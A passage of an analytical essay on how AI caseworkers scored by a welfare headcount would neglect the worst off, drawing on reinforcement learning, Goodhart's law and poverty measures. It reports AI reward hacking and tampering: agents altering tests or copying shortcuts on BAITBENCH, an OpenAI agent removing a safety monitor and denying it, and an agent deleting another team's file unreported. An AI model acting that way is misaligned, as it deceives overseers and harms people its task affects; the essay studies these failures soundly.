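|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 31% | 0.035 |
| 90 | 10 | 16% | 0.024 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.3% | 0.005 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.003% | 0.00001 |
| 30 | 70 | 1 in 800 billion | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | 90 | 1 in 9 billion billion | Practically zero |

An hour given to the person at 95 initially adds about 2,600 times as much to the expected count as an hour given to the person at 60. But the gain from each further hour given to the same person rises until that person's expected level reaches the line, then falls. If the person at 10 had already received 80 hours, one more would add as much as the first hour for the person at 90.

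Uncertainty also changes the best plan. If the planner brings four people to an expected level of exactly 100, each has only an even chance of crossing the line, so the expected count is 2. Sharing the five spare hours among them raises it only to about 2.2. The planner does better by giving no hours to the person at 60 and giving 20, 25 and 35 hours to the three people nearest the line. Each of those three then has an expected level of 115 and a 93% chance of crossing, so the expected count is 2.8.

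The planner now neglects three people instead of two, because it spends hours on a safety margin for those it has already chosen. The four-person plan is better only if the standard deviation is below about 1.9. A cruder planner that assigns hours one at a time, each where it adds most, would neglect the same three people, with an expected count of about 2.6.

### Why a learner gets no signal from people who never cross

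A system trained by reinforcement learning starts without a model of what its hours of effort achieve. It tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more than usual. If the reward is the number of people who cross the welfare line, the system can learn only from the crossings it observes.

AI companies train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts with each other. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out why this fails on tasks that are too hard. If attempt *i* in a group of *G* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0, its advantage is

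*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/(*s* + ε),

where *r̄* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

1. If every attempt fails, every *r*ᵢ is 0, and so is the average.
2. Each *r*ᵢ − *r̄* is therefore 0, which makes every advantage 0.
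3. The training update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the whole group contributes nothing.

The same happens if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ. That chance is largest when *p* is one half, and close to *Gp* when *p* is small.

Suppose that the caseworker treats each person as a separate task, makes eight attempts at each, and at first has no idea how to help anyone. For the person at 95, about 95% of the groups of eight attempts would contain both outcomes, compared with 75% for the person at 90 and 17% for the person at 80. For the person at 60 it would be one group in 4,000, and for the person at 30 one in 100 billion.

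The system can also learn more from some of these groups than from others. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of how much a system can learn from a group of pass-or-fail attempts, and all four peak when half the attempts pass. One is *k*(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1)², where *k* is the number of successes in *N* attempts. With eight attempts, it equals 0.33 for four successes, 0.14 for one and 0 for none.

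Zhang and the others also propose a remedy. When only one or two attempts in eight succeed, the model starts again from partway through a successful one. Combined with a handicap for tasks that are too easy, this head start let one model reach its earlier best level on a programming benchmark in half the time. But when all eight attempts fail, there is no successful attempt to start from, so the group is discarded. A caseworker trained like this would get better at helping the person at 80 but would still learn nothing about helping the person at 10.

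If the reward is instead the total count for all six people, rewards will vary within almost every group of attempts, because the people near the line sometimes cross and sometimes don't. The system then wrongly learns to neglect the person at 10. Every hour spent on that person could have raised someone else's chance of crossing, so attempts that include such hours receive less reward on average, and training makes them rarer.

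### When neglect outlasts the shortage

With 80 hours, the planner and the learner neglect much the same people. Their choices can differ when there are enough hours for everyone. With 325 hours, the planner would bring all six people to an expected level of 115, for an expected count of 5.6. A learner that had settled on serving only the three people nearest the line would score 3 almost every time. Moving a few hours to anyone else would not detectably change its score, so it might go on neglecting the other three indefinitely. *RLVP* (2026) makes the general point that a pass-or-fail signal does not distinguish between attempts when they all fail or all succeed.

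The outcome depends on where the learner starts. If it began by giving everyone an equal share of about 54 hours, the person at 30 would cross the line roughly once in 18 trials, often enough for the learner to learn that more hours help.

Learners can also lose abilities. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald trained bidders in a repeated auction with a sharp threshold between winning and losing bids. Some bidders improved at first and then fell to earning almost nothing, because they now rarely made the bids from which they could have learned to do better. Smaller or smoother updates often prevented this, but not always. A caseworker might similarly stop helping the person at 60 after a run of bad luck and never see a reason to start again, though nobody has tested this with people and a welfare line.

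### What could restore the signal

A system that never succeeds at hard cases may still learn to solve them by training on easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never found one, so its reward was always zero. Four training methods failed, including three designed to cope with rare success. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points each, the model eventually solved the original task as well.

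Other easy examples did not help. With two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With five very short ones, it learned to look up the answer. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. This means the caseworker's practice on people near the line would help people far below it only if both groups needed the same kind of help. Learning to correct a mistake on a benefit form probably teaches little about finding a home for someone who sleeps outside.

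A second remedy is to reward partial progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, so that the reward rises gradually instead of jumping at the pass mark. *RLVP* illustrates this with four attempts to fix the same software bug, all of which fail the final test. A small bonus for measurable progress and a penalty for destructive commands give the attempts different scores, so the model can still learn from them.

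The way the system measures progress matters. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh credited each step according to how much it raised the chance of eventual success, so where nothing ever succeeded, no step earned credit. A caseworker that earned credit for raising someone's estimated chance of crossing the line would have the same problem with the person at 10. If it earned credit for points of welfare instead, an hour spent on that person would immediately earn as much as an hour spent on anyone else.

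A third option keeps the pass-or-fail measure but changes what the system maximizes. Ordinary training maximizes the probability of success, *q*, while the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes log *q*. According to that paper, ordinary training is a first approximation to this method and leaves out the terms that contain the information about rare successes. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, maximizing log *q* multiplies each task's contribution by 1/*q*, so a task the system completes one time in a hundred gets a weight of 100.

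Neither paper is about welfare, but the change would reverse the order of priority in the six-person case. If a planner maximized the sum of log *q* over the six people, the first hour would be worth 0.11 for the person at 95, 0.24 for the person at 80 and 0.91 for the person at 10. With 80 hours, the planner would raise the people at 10 and 30 to 60 each, as someone who put the worst off first would. The expected count would be about 0.5, hardly more than if the planner had done nothing.

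This would not help if the person at 10 never crosses the line during training. The training formula averages over successful attempts, and without any, the weight has nothing to multiply.

### What language models do as allocators

A language model that is given the score only in its instructions has not been trained to raise that particular count, and it can use the rest of the instructions to infer what the operators want. It might start with the people who need the least help to reach the line, help the worst off anyway, or ask the operators which they prefer. Experiments on how models allocate resources give some idea of what to expect.

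The largest test is the Social Welfare Function benchmark from *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). In it, 20 language models handed out tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of unequal ability. Each of the 63 test cases contained 50 mathematics or general-knowledge tasks, and a task that one recipient failed could go to another. The experiment treats tasks as job opportunities, so a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it gets.

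After each round, the allocating model received its return and its Gini coefficient. The return is the number of successes divided by the cost of the recipients' answers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and near 1 when one recipient gets them all. The overall score is (1 − Gini) × return. Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules.

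| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far goes first | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Highest returns go first | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models and distributed tasks more equally than any of them did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian and produce severe inequality for the sake of output. If that is right, a model might readily leave out people who take a lot of effort to help.

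But the models weren't very good at raising output either. None achieved even 60% of the return from the rule of favouring high returns, so much of the inequality did nothing to raise output. Shi and colleagues found that models ranked highly as chatbots tended to trust recipients' initial ratings over their actual performance. Some of the inequality therefore reflects bad judgement about who was productive, rather than a view about how much inequality is acceptable.

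A follow-up with ten of the models came closest to testing what happens when a model is told its score. Promising rewards for an equal distribution raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average, and threatening penalties for inequality had the same effect. Presenting fairness as a value that the model should hold raised it by only 0.02. The promise of rewards also reduced the average return by about 7. The models responded to stated incentives, but most still distributed tasks very unequally. Mentioning a floor compliance score would probably push a model some way toward maximizing it, though not necessarily all the way.

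Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each model ten problems from an earlier study of human subjects, repeating each problem 100 times. The task was to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes with money as well, among people who valued them differently.

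The models rarely chose the division that left everyone equally well off, though people often did. In one problem, 32.6% of people proposed the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. The models mostly proposed efficient divisions, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the results were very unequal. They also often proposed divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, and improving the worst-off person's position was secondary to this.

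The results changed when the models could choose from a list of options. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in over 70% of its answers overall. The other two models almost never did. So a model that picks the fairest plan from a list might not produce that plan when it has to draw one up itself, which is what the caseworker has to do.

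The models' explanations suggest why. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom leads to equality. Maximizing the number of people who reach the line is much easier. When the effects of helping are certain, the best method is to help people one at a time, starting with whoever needs the least to reach it. A model's habit of using simple procedures would therefore hinder it less in favouring people just below the line than in dividing goods fairly.

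More recently, in *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues asked models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, to imagine receiving a share of some treasure and judge whether it was acceptable. The models did not allocate anything themselves, but they set a higher standard for an acceptable share than people did. In the three models whose reasoning the researchers examined, the wording of the question usually affected how they decided more than the fairness of the division did. If this carries over to models that do allocate, "get as many people as possible to 100" and "help these people escape poverty" could lead to quite different plans, even with the same score.

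None of these three studies involves a welfare floor. In the Social Welfare Function benchmark, a recipient's first task counts as much as its twentieth, and Han and colleagues leave out need-based standards of fairness. No published experiment appears to have scored language models on how many people reach such a floor and then checked who was left out.

This experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the benchmark's 12 recipients unequal starting totals, set a minimum, and supply too few tasks for everyone to reach it. They would tell one group of models only the score, a second group both the score and its purpose, and a third only the purpose. If there was triage, the groups would differ in how many tasks they gave to the recipients who started furthest behind.

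### Scores used in training and scores that are only reported

Whether the score shapes the system depends on what its operators do with it. If they train on it, every update makes the system a little more likely to do whatever raises the count, even if no one has told it to. An instruction to look after the worst off comes later and works against habits formed in training.

A score that operators only report has no such effect by itself. The caseworker could raise the people at 10 and 30 to 60 each. The monthly report would show hardly any crossings, but the system would do the same next month.

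But people act on reports. Suppose a company offers a city two versions of the caseworker. One concentrates on the three people nearest the line and averages 2.8 crossings, while the other helps the two worst off and averages 0.5. If the city compares only the counts, it will keep the first. If it does this with each new release, it will select for triage much as training would, but more slowly, even if nobody involved intends it.

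### Whether a system faithful to human intent would triage

One reply is that a well-designed AI system would see that its operators don't want it to abandon the person at 10. They want people to be less poor, and they chose the count because it was easy to measure. On this view, triage is a fault of systems that follow their instructions too literally.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, supports part of this reply. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and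 beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

Two of the other values also count against silent neglect. Minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people it affects. The person at 10 gives the system no instructions, but the system's plan plainly affects them.

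*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that criticizes two mistakes: purely literal obedience, and putting the model's own judgement in place of the user's, as when a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A caseworker would make the second mistake if it quietly moved hours from the person at 95 to the person at 10 because it had decided that its operators were really prioritarians. If the system thinks its operators might not endorse their request on reflection, it should check with them.

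In the six-person case, the system would therefore tell its operators that the plan with the highest expected count gives nothing to the people at 60, 30 and 10, and ask whether they want that. Many operators would probably say no. Asking would be an improvement on a planner or a learner, neither of which would raise the question.

Others would say yes. A city may have a legal duty to get as many households as possible above a minimum income, or its officials may agree with Frankfurt that this is the right aim. The operators then intend triage, and a faithful system will carry it out. Faithfulness to intent protects the worst off only when the people giving the instructions care about them. The moral objection to headcount sufficientarianism still applies, but to the city's policy rather than to how the system interpreted it.

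It is also uncertain how far models behave as the Spec describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The week before, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The choice between probably lifting three people over the line and helping two people in misery is one such case.

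The reply is weakest for a system trained on the count. Its developers may have told it to follow the spirit of its instructions, but if it was rewarded only when people crossed the line, it would have gained nothing by asking about the person at 10, and acting on the answer would usually have lowered its score.

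## Whether favouring people near the line is a case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure often becomes less reliable once someone tries to control it. When operators score a caseworker on crossings and it then spends almost no hours on the people at 30 and 10, this is an example of the law only if the operators wanted something other than crossings.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

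The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) also gives the simpler, better-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

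*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. The goal is what someone values, and the proxy is a measurable quantity they optimize in its place. Suppose for now that a city scores the caseworker on crossings but wants its poor residents to be less poor. Three of the variants then fit triage toward the line quite well.

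Regressional Goodhart is the variant that fits least. In it, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for upward errors. If the caseworker's estimates of welfare are slightly wrong, and it stops helping each person at the first reading of 100, it will tend to stop on a reading that is too high. The count will then include some people who are still slightly below the line. But this doesn't explain why two people get no help, because triage also happens when every reading is accurate.

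In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held under ordinary conditions fails when optimizing the proxy creates unfamiliar ones. The city may have noticed that in years when more people had enough, the poorest were better off too. If a caseworker concentrates on people near the line, more people have enough but nothing changes at the bottom, a combination that doesn't appear in the city's records. Many proxies are least reliable at their highest values, but a count of six out of six means that nobody is short, while a count of four could leave the other two people at 99 or at 0.

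Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation and changes what produced it. In the city's good years, a growing economy may have both raised the count and helped the poorest. Paying to lift people just over the line raises the count directly without improving the economy, so the people further down get no benefit. This is the same failure as the extremal one, described by its causes, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the variants often occur together.

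Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. It includes "cobra effects", after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an incentive changes the agent's goal to

*G*(new) = *G*(old) + *M*,

where *M* is the measure. A teacher's old goal includes wanting every pupil to learn, which limits how far an incentive can shift their effort. A system trained only on the count has little or no old goal to set against *M*. The model also separates agents who change how the measure comes about, as the cobra breeders did, from agents who just select harder for a high score. Triage belongs with the second group, since the caseworker is helping real people over the line that the city chose.

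### When the count is the aim

All of this assumes that the goal differs from the proxy. If a city agrees with Frankfurt that as many people as possible should have enough, the count measures its goal directly. A system that gets better at raising the count then advances that goal, and there is no relationship between proxy and goal that could break down. The moral objection to the goal remains, and better measurement would not answer it.

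If the city wanted its poor residents to be less poor and chose the count because it was cheap to collect, the same plan is an example of proxy failure. The caseworker's hours and results are the same in both cities, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the caseworker.

One test of whether the count is the city's aim or a proxy is how the city would rank plans if it knew everyone's exact level. The count is the aim if the city would still rank plans by the number of crossings, and a proxy if it would start to consider the size of people's gaps. Some cities would fall in between. On Timmer's weighted view, a crossing has some value of its own, so the count is one part of the aim, and a system that maximizes only the count neglects the rest.

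To show that the count has failed as a proxy, we have to say what the city wants when it can't bring everyone up to the line. Saying that the count stands in for everyone having enough doesn't settle this, because that ideal, taken literally, gives us no way to rank one shortage above another.

### Whether the count is hackable

Researchers who train AI systems use the term reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected proxy score of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its expected true value. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

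*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, some change that improves the score makes things worse.

To apply the definition, we can treat each way of spending the caseworker's hours as a policy and the count as the proxy. For the true aim, suppose the city accepts the squared-gap rule, under which an outcome is better if its sum of squared gaps is smaller. Large gaps then matter disproportionately, so giving the person at 10 a first unit reduces the sum by 179, while raising the person at 95 all the way to the line reduces it by only 25.

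| Outcome in the six-person case | People with enough | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 15,125 |
| 80 units, people at 30 and 10 raised to 60 | 0 | 5,325 |
| 80 units in equal shares | 2 | 9,844 |
| 80 units, four crossings, five units unspent | 4 | 13,000 |
| 30 units, two crossings, 15 units unspent | 2 | 15,000 |
| 30 units and five taken from the person at 10 | 3 | 15,525 |

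The second row has the smallest sum of squared gaps that 80 units can achieve. Switching from that allocation to the one that moves four people across the line raises the count from 0 to 4, but it also raises the sum from 5,325 to 13,000. The count is therefore hackable if the squared-gap rule is the true aim.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a house-cleaning robot to explain when a score can safely leave things out. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the score covers only the attic and the bedroom, no improvement in the score can make the house worse overall. If it covers only the attic, the robot can score higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. Omissions are harmless as long as all the omitted things together matter less than any single thing included. The count fails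 this condition by a wide margin, because it leaves out every improvement that ends below the line.

Almost any other proxy would fail too. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true aim does or ranks them all equally. The total gap, for example, is hackable. Spending 80 units on the four people nearest the line, with the last five going to the person at 30, leaves a total gap of 155, while spending 79 units on the two people at the bottom leaves 156. The first plan does better on the total gap, but its sum of squared gaps is 12,325, compared with 5,406 for the second.

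Whether the count can be hacked also depends on the options available. If the caseworker could choose only how many people to lift, starting with the nearest, each crossing would reduce the sum of squared gaps, from 15,125 to 15,100, 15,000, 14,600 and 13,000. The count would then be a safe guide, but it becomes a bad one when the options include plans that help the people at the bottom.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because a system may never find the harmful policy. This offers little reassurance here, because the harmful plan is the one that maximizes the count, and a planner finds it by helping the people nearest the line first.

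### Whether anything gets worse

The four crossings compare badly with the best use of 80 units, but they are better than doing nothing, because they reduce the sum from 15,125 to 13,000. The sum cannot rise as long as the caseworker only gives, since nobody's gap can grow. The people at 30 and 10 miss out on help, but they end up no further from the line than before.

Many accounts of Goodhart's law describe a stronger effect, in which optimizing a proxy first improves what people care about and then damages it. Karwowski and colleagues tested for this in simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated true rewards and a range of imperfect proxies for each. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments as they trained harder on the proxy.

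The six-person case shows the pattern if the caseworker has 30 units and may also take points from people. Moving the first person over the line reduces the sum of squared gaps from 15,125 to 15,100, and moving the second reduces it to 15,000. Moving the third uses five points taken from the person at 10 and raises the sum to 15,525. The count rises at every step, but by the squared-gap rule the final outcome is worse than doing nothing.

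If the person at 30 loses the five points, the sum is 15,325, still above the starting figure. If the person at 60 loses them, the sum is 15,025, slightly below it. The count is three in either case. Without outside help, three crossings require taking 35 points from the other three people, and the sum is then between about 18,600 and 20,600, depending on who loses the points.

Stopping after the second crossing would avoid the decline, and Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping method for such cases. But a city that tracked the sum of squared gaps closely enough to know when to stop could have scored the caseworker on that sum from the beginning.

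Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that builds in a comparison with a starting point. They find the earlier definition too restrictive, because it accepts almost no proxy as unhackable. They also want to exclude scores that had nothing to do with the aim in the first place. On their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking is possible if

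*J*(best policy by the proxy) < *J*(reference policy),

where *J* measures true value.

Whether this counts as hacking then depends on the reference policy. The four crossings are an improvement on doing nothing, so by that comparison there is no hacking. They are worse than equal shares of about 13 units per person, because the sum is 13,000 rather than the 9,844 it would be under equal shares. The correlation that the definition requires is plausible here, since everyone who has enough has a gap of zero and everyone else has a larger one.

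The choice matters in practice. If the 80 hours are newly funded, the city can fairly say that the caseworker made things better. If the city took the hours from human caseworkers who used to share them equally, the people at 30 and 10 have each lost about 13 points of help, which has much the same effect as taking points from them, even though the new system never did so.

### A theorem that does not cover counts

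Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that optimizing an incomplete proxy can lead to unlimited harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

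In their first theorem, they prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

1. Suppose that the robot has finished and some omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy does not change, and some resources become available.
3. Use them to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy goes up, so the robot had not finished.

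The second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimization eventually brings the person's utility below any given level.

Both theorems assume that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing, so that any small gain in an included attribute raises it a little. The count is neither, because it jumps by one at the line and is flat everywhere else. Step 3 of the proof therefore fails, since an extra point for someone who already has 100 adds nothing to the score. With 80 units and permission to take, the caseworker would take nothing from the person at 10, because even all ten of their points would not be enough to get a fifth person across the line.

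The count also leaves nobody out, since it depends on all six people's levels, even though it ignores most changes in them. The theorems are about proxies that ignore some attributes altogether, such as the total welfare of the four people nearest the line. A robot that maximized that total and could move points freely would take everything from the other two.

The count isn't safe just because it falls outside the theorem, as the example with 30 units shows. The protection its flat stretches provide also disappears once results are uncertain, because every extra point then slightly raises someone's chance of crossing the line, as in the earlier casework example with random results. In that example, a planner with 80 hours who could also move points between people would take all 40 points from the two people at 30 and 10 and bring the other four to an expected level of about 111. The expected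 count would rise from 2.8 to about 3.5, but two people would have nothing, and the sum of squared gaps, calculated from expected levels, would be 20,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that gains in the proxy are gains in utility if the robot has to keep every omitted attribute constant and its proxy values the included ones correctly. The ban on taking is a similar constraint in the six-person case. It does not make the caseworker help the people at the bottom, but it does stop the caseworker from taking what they already have to move others over the line.

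### How much a proxy loses

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because harm follows only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose we care about the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can be negative, and resources limit us to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone gives an *x* of about 4.25 and a *y* of 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which of them will lose.

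It is too strong because it excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get. Proxies can still do harm when there is such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best achievable outcomes, so maximizing the proxy cannot give the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any achievable outcome in which it was at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave us worse off than we are now. Both results rely on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, so they don't cover the count either.

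Neth's two measures of loss apply to the headcount because they only compare outcomes. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the outcome that ranks highest on the proxy is than the best available outcome. Actual proxy loss is how much worse that same outcome is than the status quo. For the four crossings, ideal loss is 13,000 − 5,325 = 7,675, and actual loss is 13,000 − 15,125 = −2,125, which is a gain. With 30 units and five taken from the person at 10, actual loss is 400.

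These figures describe the disagreement about triage better than a yes-or-no answer does. If the squared-gap rule is the true aim, a caseworker with 80 new hours does some good but misses most of the good those hours could have done. If the count is the true aim, we measure both kinds of loss by how many people cross the line, and the ideal loss is zero.

### Triage and tampering

A system can also raise its score without helping anyone. It might move the line, drop difficult cases from the records or report that people are doing better than they are. When an agent corrupts the process that produces its score, Skalse and colleagues call this reward tampering, which they treat as a special case of reward hacking.

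| What the caseworker does | Reported result | People who really have 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the line to 60 and helps nobody | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Lifts four people and deletes the other two from the register | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Lifts four people and records the person at 30 as having 100 | 5 of 6 | 4 |
| Lifts four people and reports it accurately | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Only the last row is triage alone. An auditor who kept the line at 100 and visited all six people would expose the first three reports and confirm the fourth. Audits are therefore a good defence against tampering, but they can't detect anything wrong with triage, because the count is accurate. (Deleting people pays only if the score is a share. A plain count would stay at four.)

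Tampering and triage also differ morally. A committed headcount sufficientarian would condemn tampering as firmly as any critic would, because it does not increase the number of people who have enough. Tampering is therefore a failure of the measure on any view of what the city should want, whereas triage counts as one only on some views.

Some cases fall in between. The caseworker could persuade the person at 10 to move to another city, which would raise the share of residents with enough without falsifying any records. Schools that taught pupils near the pass mark how to answer one particular test did something similar, because the pupils really passed but may not have learned the subject. Skalse and colleagues find the boundary somewhat imprecise for a different reason. A designer could in principle write a reward that penalized every form of tampering, and tampering would then be like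 any other behaviour that a reward can penalize or not.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies the ways coding agents cheat when their reward depends on automated tests. Some agents change the expected answers, which is like moving the line, or mark tests to be skipped, which is like deleting people from the register. Others write code that works only for the tests they can see.

### Reward hacking in language models

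In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues measured how often AI agents take a shortcut that raises a score but defeats the score's purpose. They asked seven agents to build models that predict numbers or labels from tables of data, and to score as high as possible on a public test set. Each task contained a planted shortcut that would not work on a second, hidden test set.

In one task, each row came from a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could learn the real pattern or copy the earlier results for each source. Copying gave excellent scores on the public test but was useless on the hidden test, where all the sources were new.

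Two language models classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The hidden scores support these classifications, although both models were given those scores. On the two tasks that involved predicting numbers, the typical error in the hacked runs was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with about 0.01 higher in the other runs.

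Telling the agents not to rely on such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents seem to have recognized the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called reward hacking. This counts against the hope that a caseworker trained or told to raise a count would hold back once it realized that the count didn't measure what mattered.

Cheating can also make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Triage has no such effect on the headcount, which still accurately measures how many people have enough.

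Newer models vary widely in how often they hack their reward. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the first results of a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

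None of these tests requires a model to divide help among people, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would avoid triage. A model could report its results honestly and still give the person at 10 nothing. One of Gray Swan's scenarios does resemble the variant with taking, because the agent met its target by taking something from people the target left out. Its task was to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

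## Scoring rules that count how far below the line people are

In *Poverty* (1976), the economist Amartya Sen proposed a replacement for the headcount ratio, which he considered very crude because it fails two simple conditions. Measured poverty should rise when someone below the line loses income, and also when someone below the line gives income to anyone richer. The headcount doesn't change in the first case, and in the second it falls if the transfer lifts the recipient over the line.

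Sen had already described the favouring of people just below the line three years earlier in *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*, when Indian politicians wanted credit for progress on *garibi hatao*, or "abolish poverty". He pointed out that the headcount gives policymakers credit for moving these people a little higher, but none for helping much poorer people unless the help is very large. He saw a similar approach in rural development schemes that concentrated on small farmers whom officials thought "potentially viable".

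### The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke family

The standard measures of depth come from *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Thorbecke, Foster and Greer, 1984), which grew out of a study of food poverty in Kenya. If *n* is the size of the population, *z* is the line and *g*ᵢ is person *i*'s gap, the measures have the form

*P*(α) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ/*z*)ᵅ,

where the sum covers only people below the line and α is a power that the user chooses.

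When α is 0, everyone below the line adds 1 to the sum, so the measure is the headcount ratio. When α is 1, it is the average gap as a share of the line. When α is 2, each person's gap is weighted by its own size, and for a fixed population and line the measure ranks outcomes as the squared-gap rule does. As α grows without limit, only the poorest person's position matters. At the start of the six-person case, the measures for α = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.39 and 0.25.

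The power also determines whose contribution to the measure falls most when they receive one more unit. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) explain in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that, for any α above 0, a small amount of help reduces a person's contribution at a rate proportional to their gap raised to the power α − 1. With α = 2, a little help for the person at 10 counts 18 times as much as the same help for the person at 95, because their gaps are 90 and 5. With α = 1, it counts the same for both.

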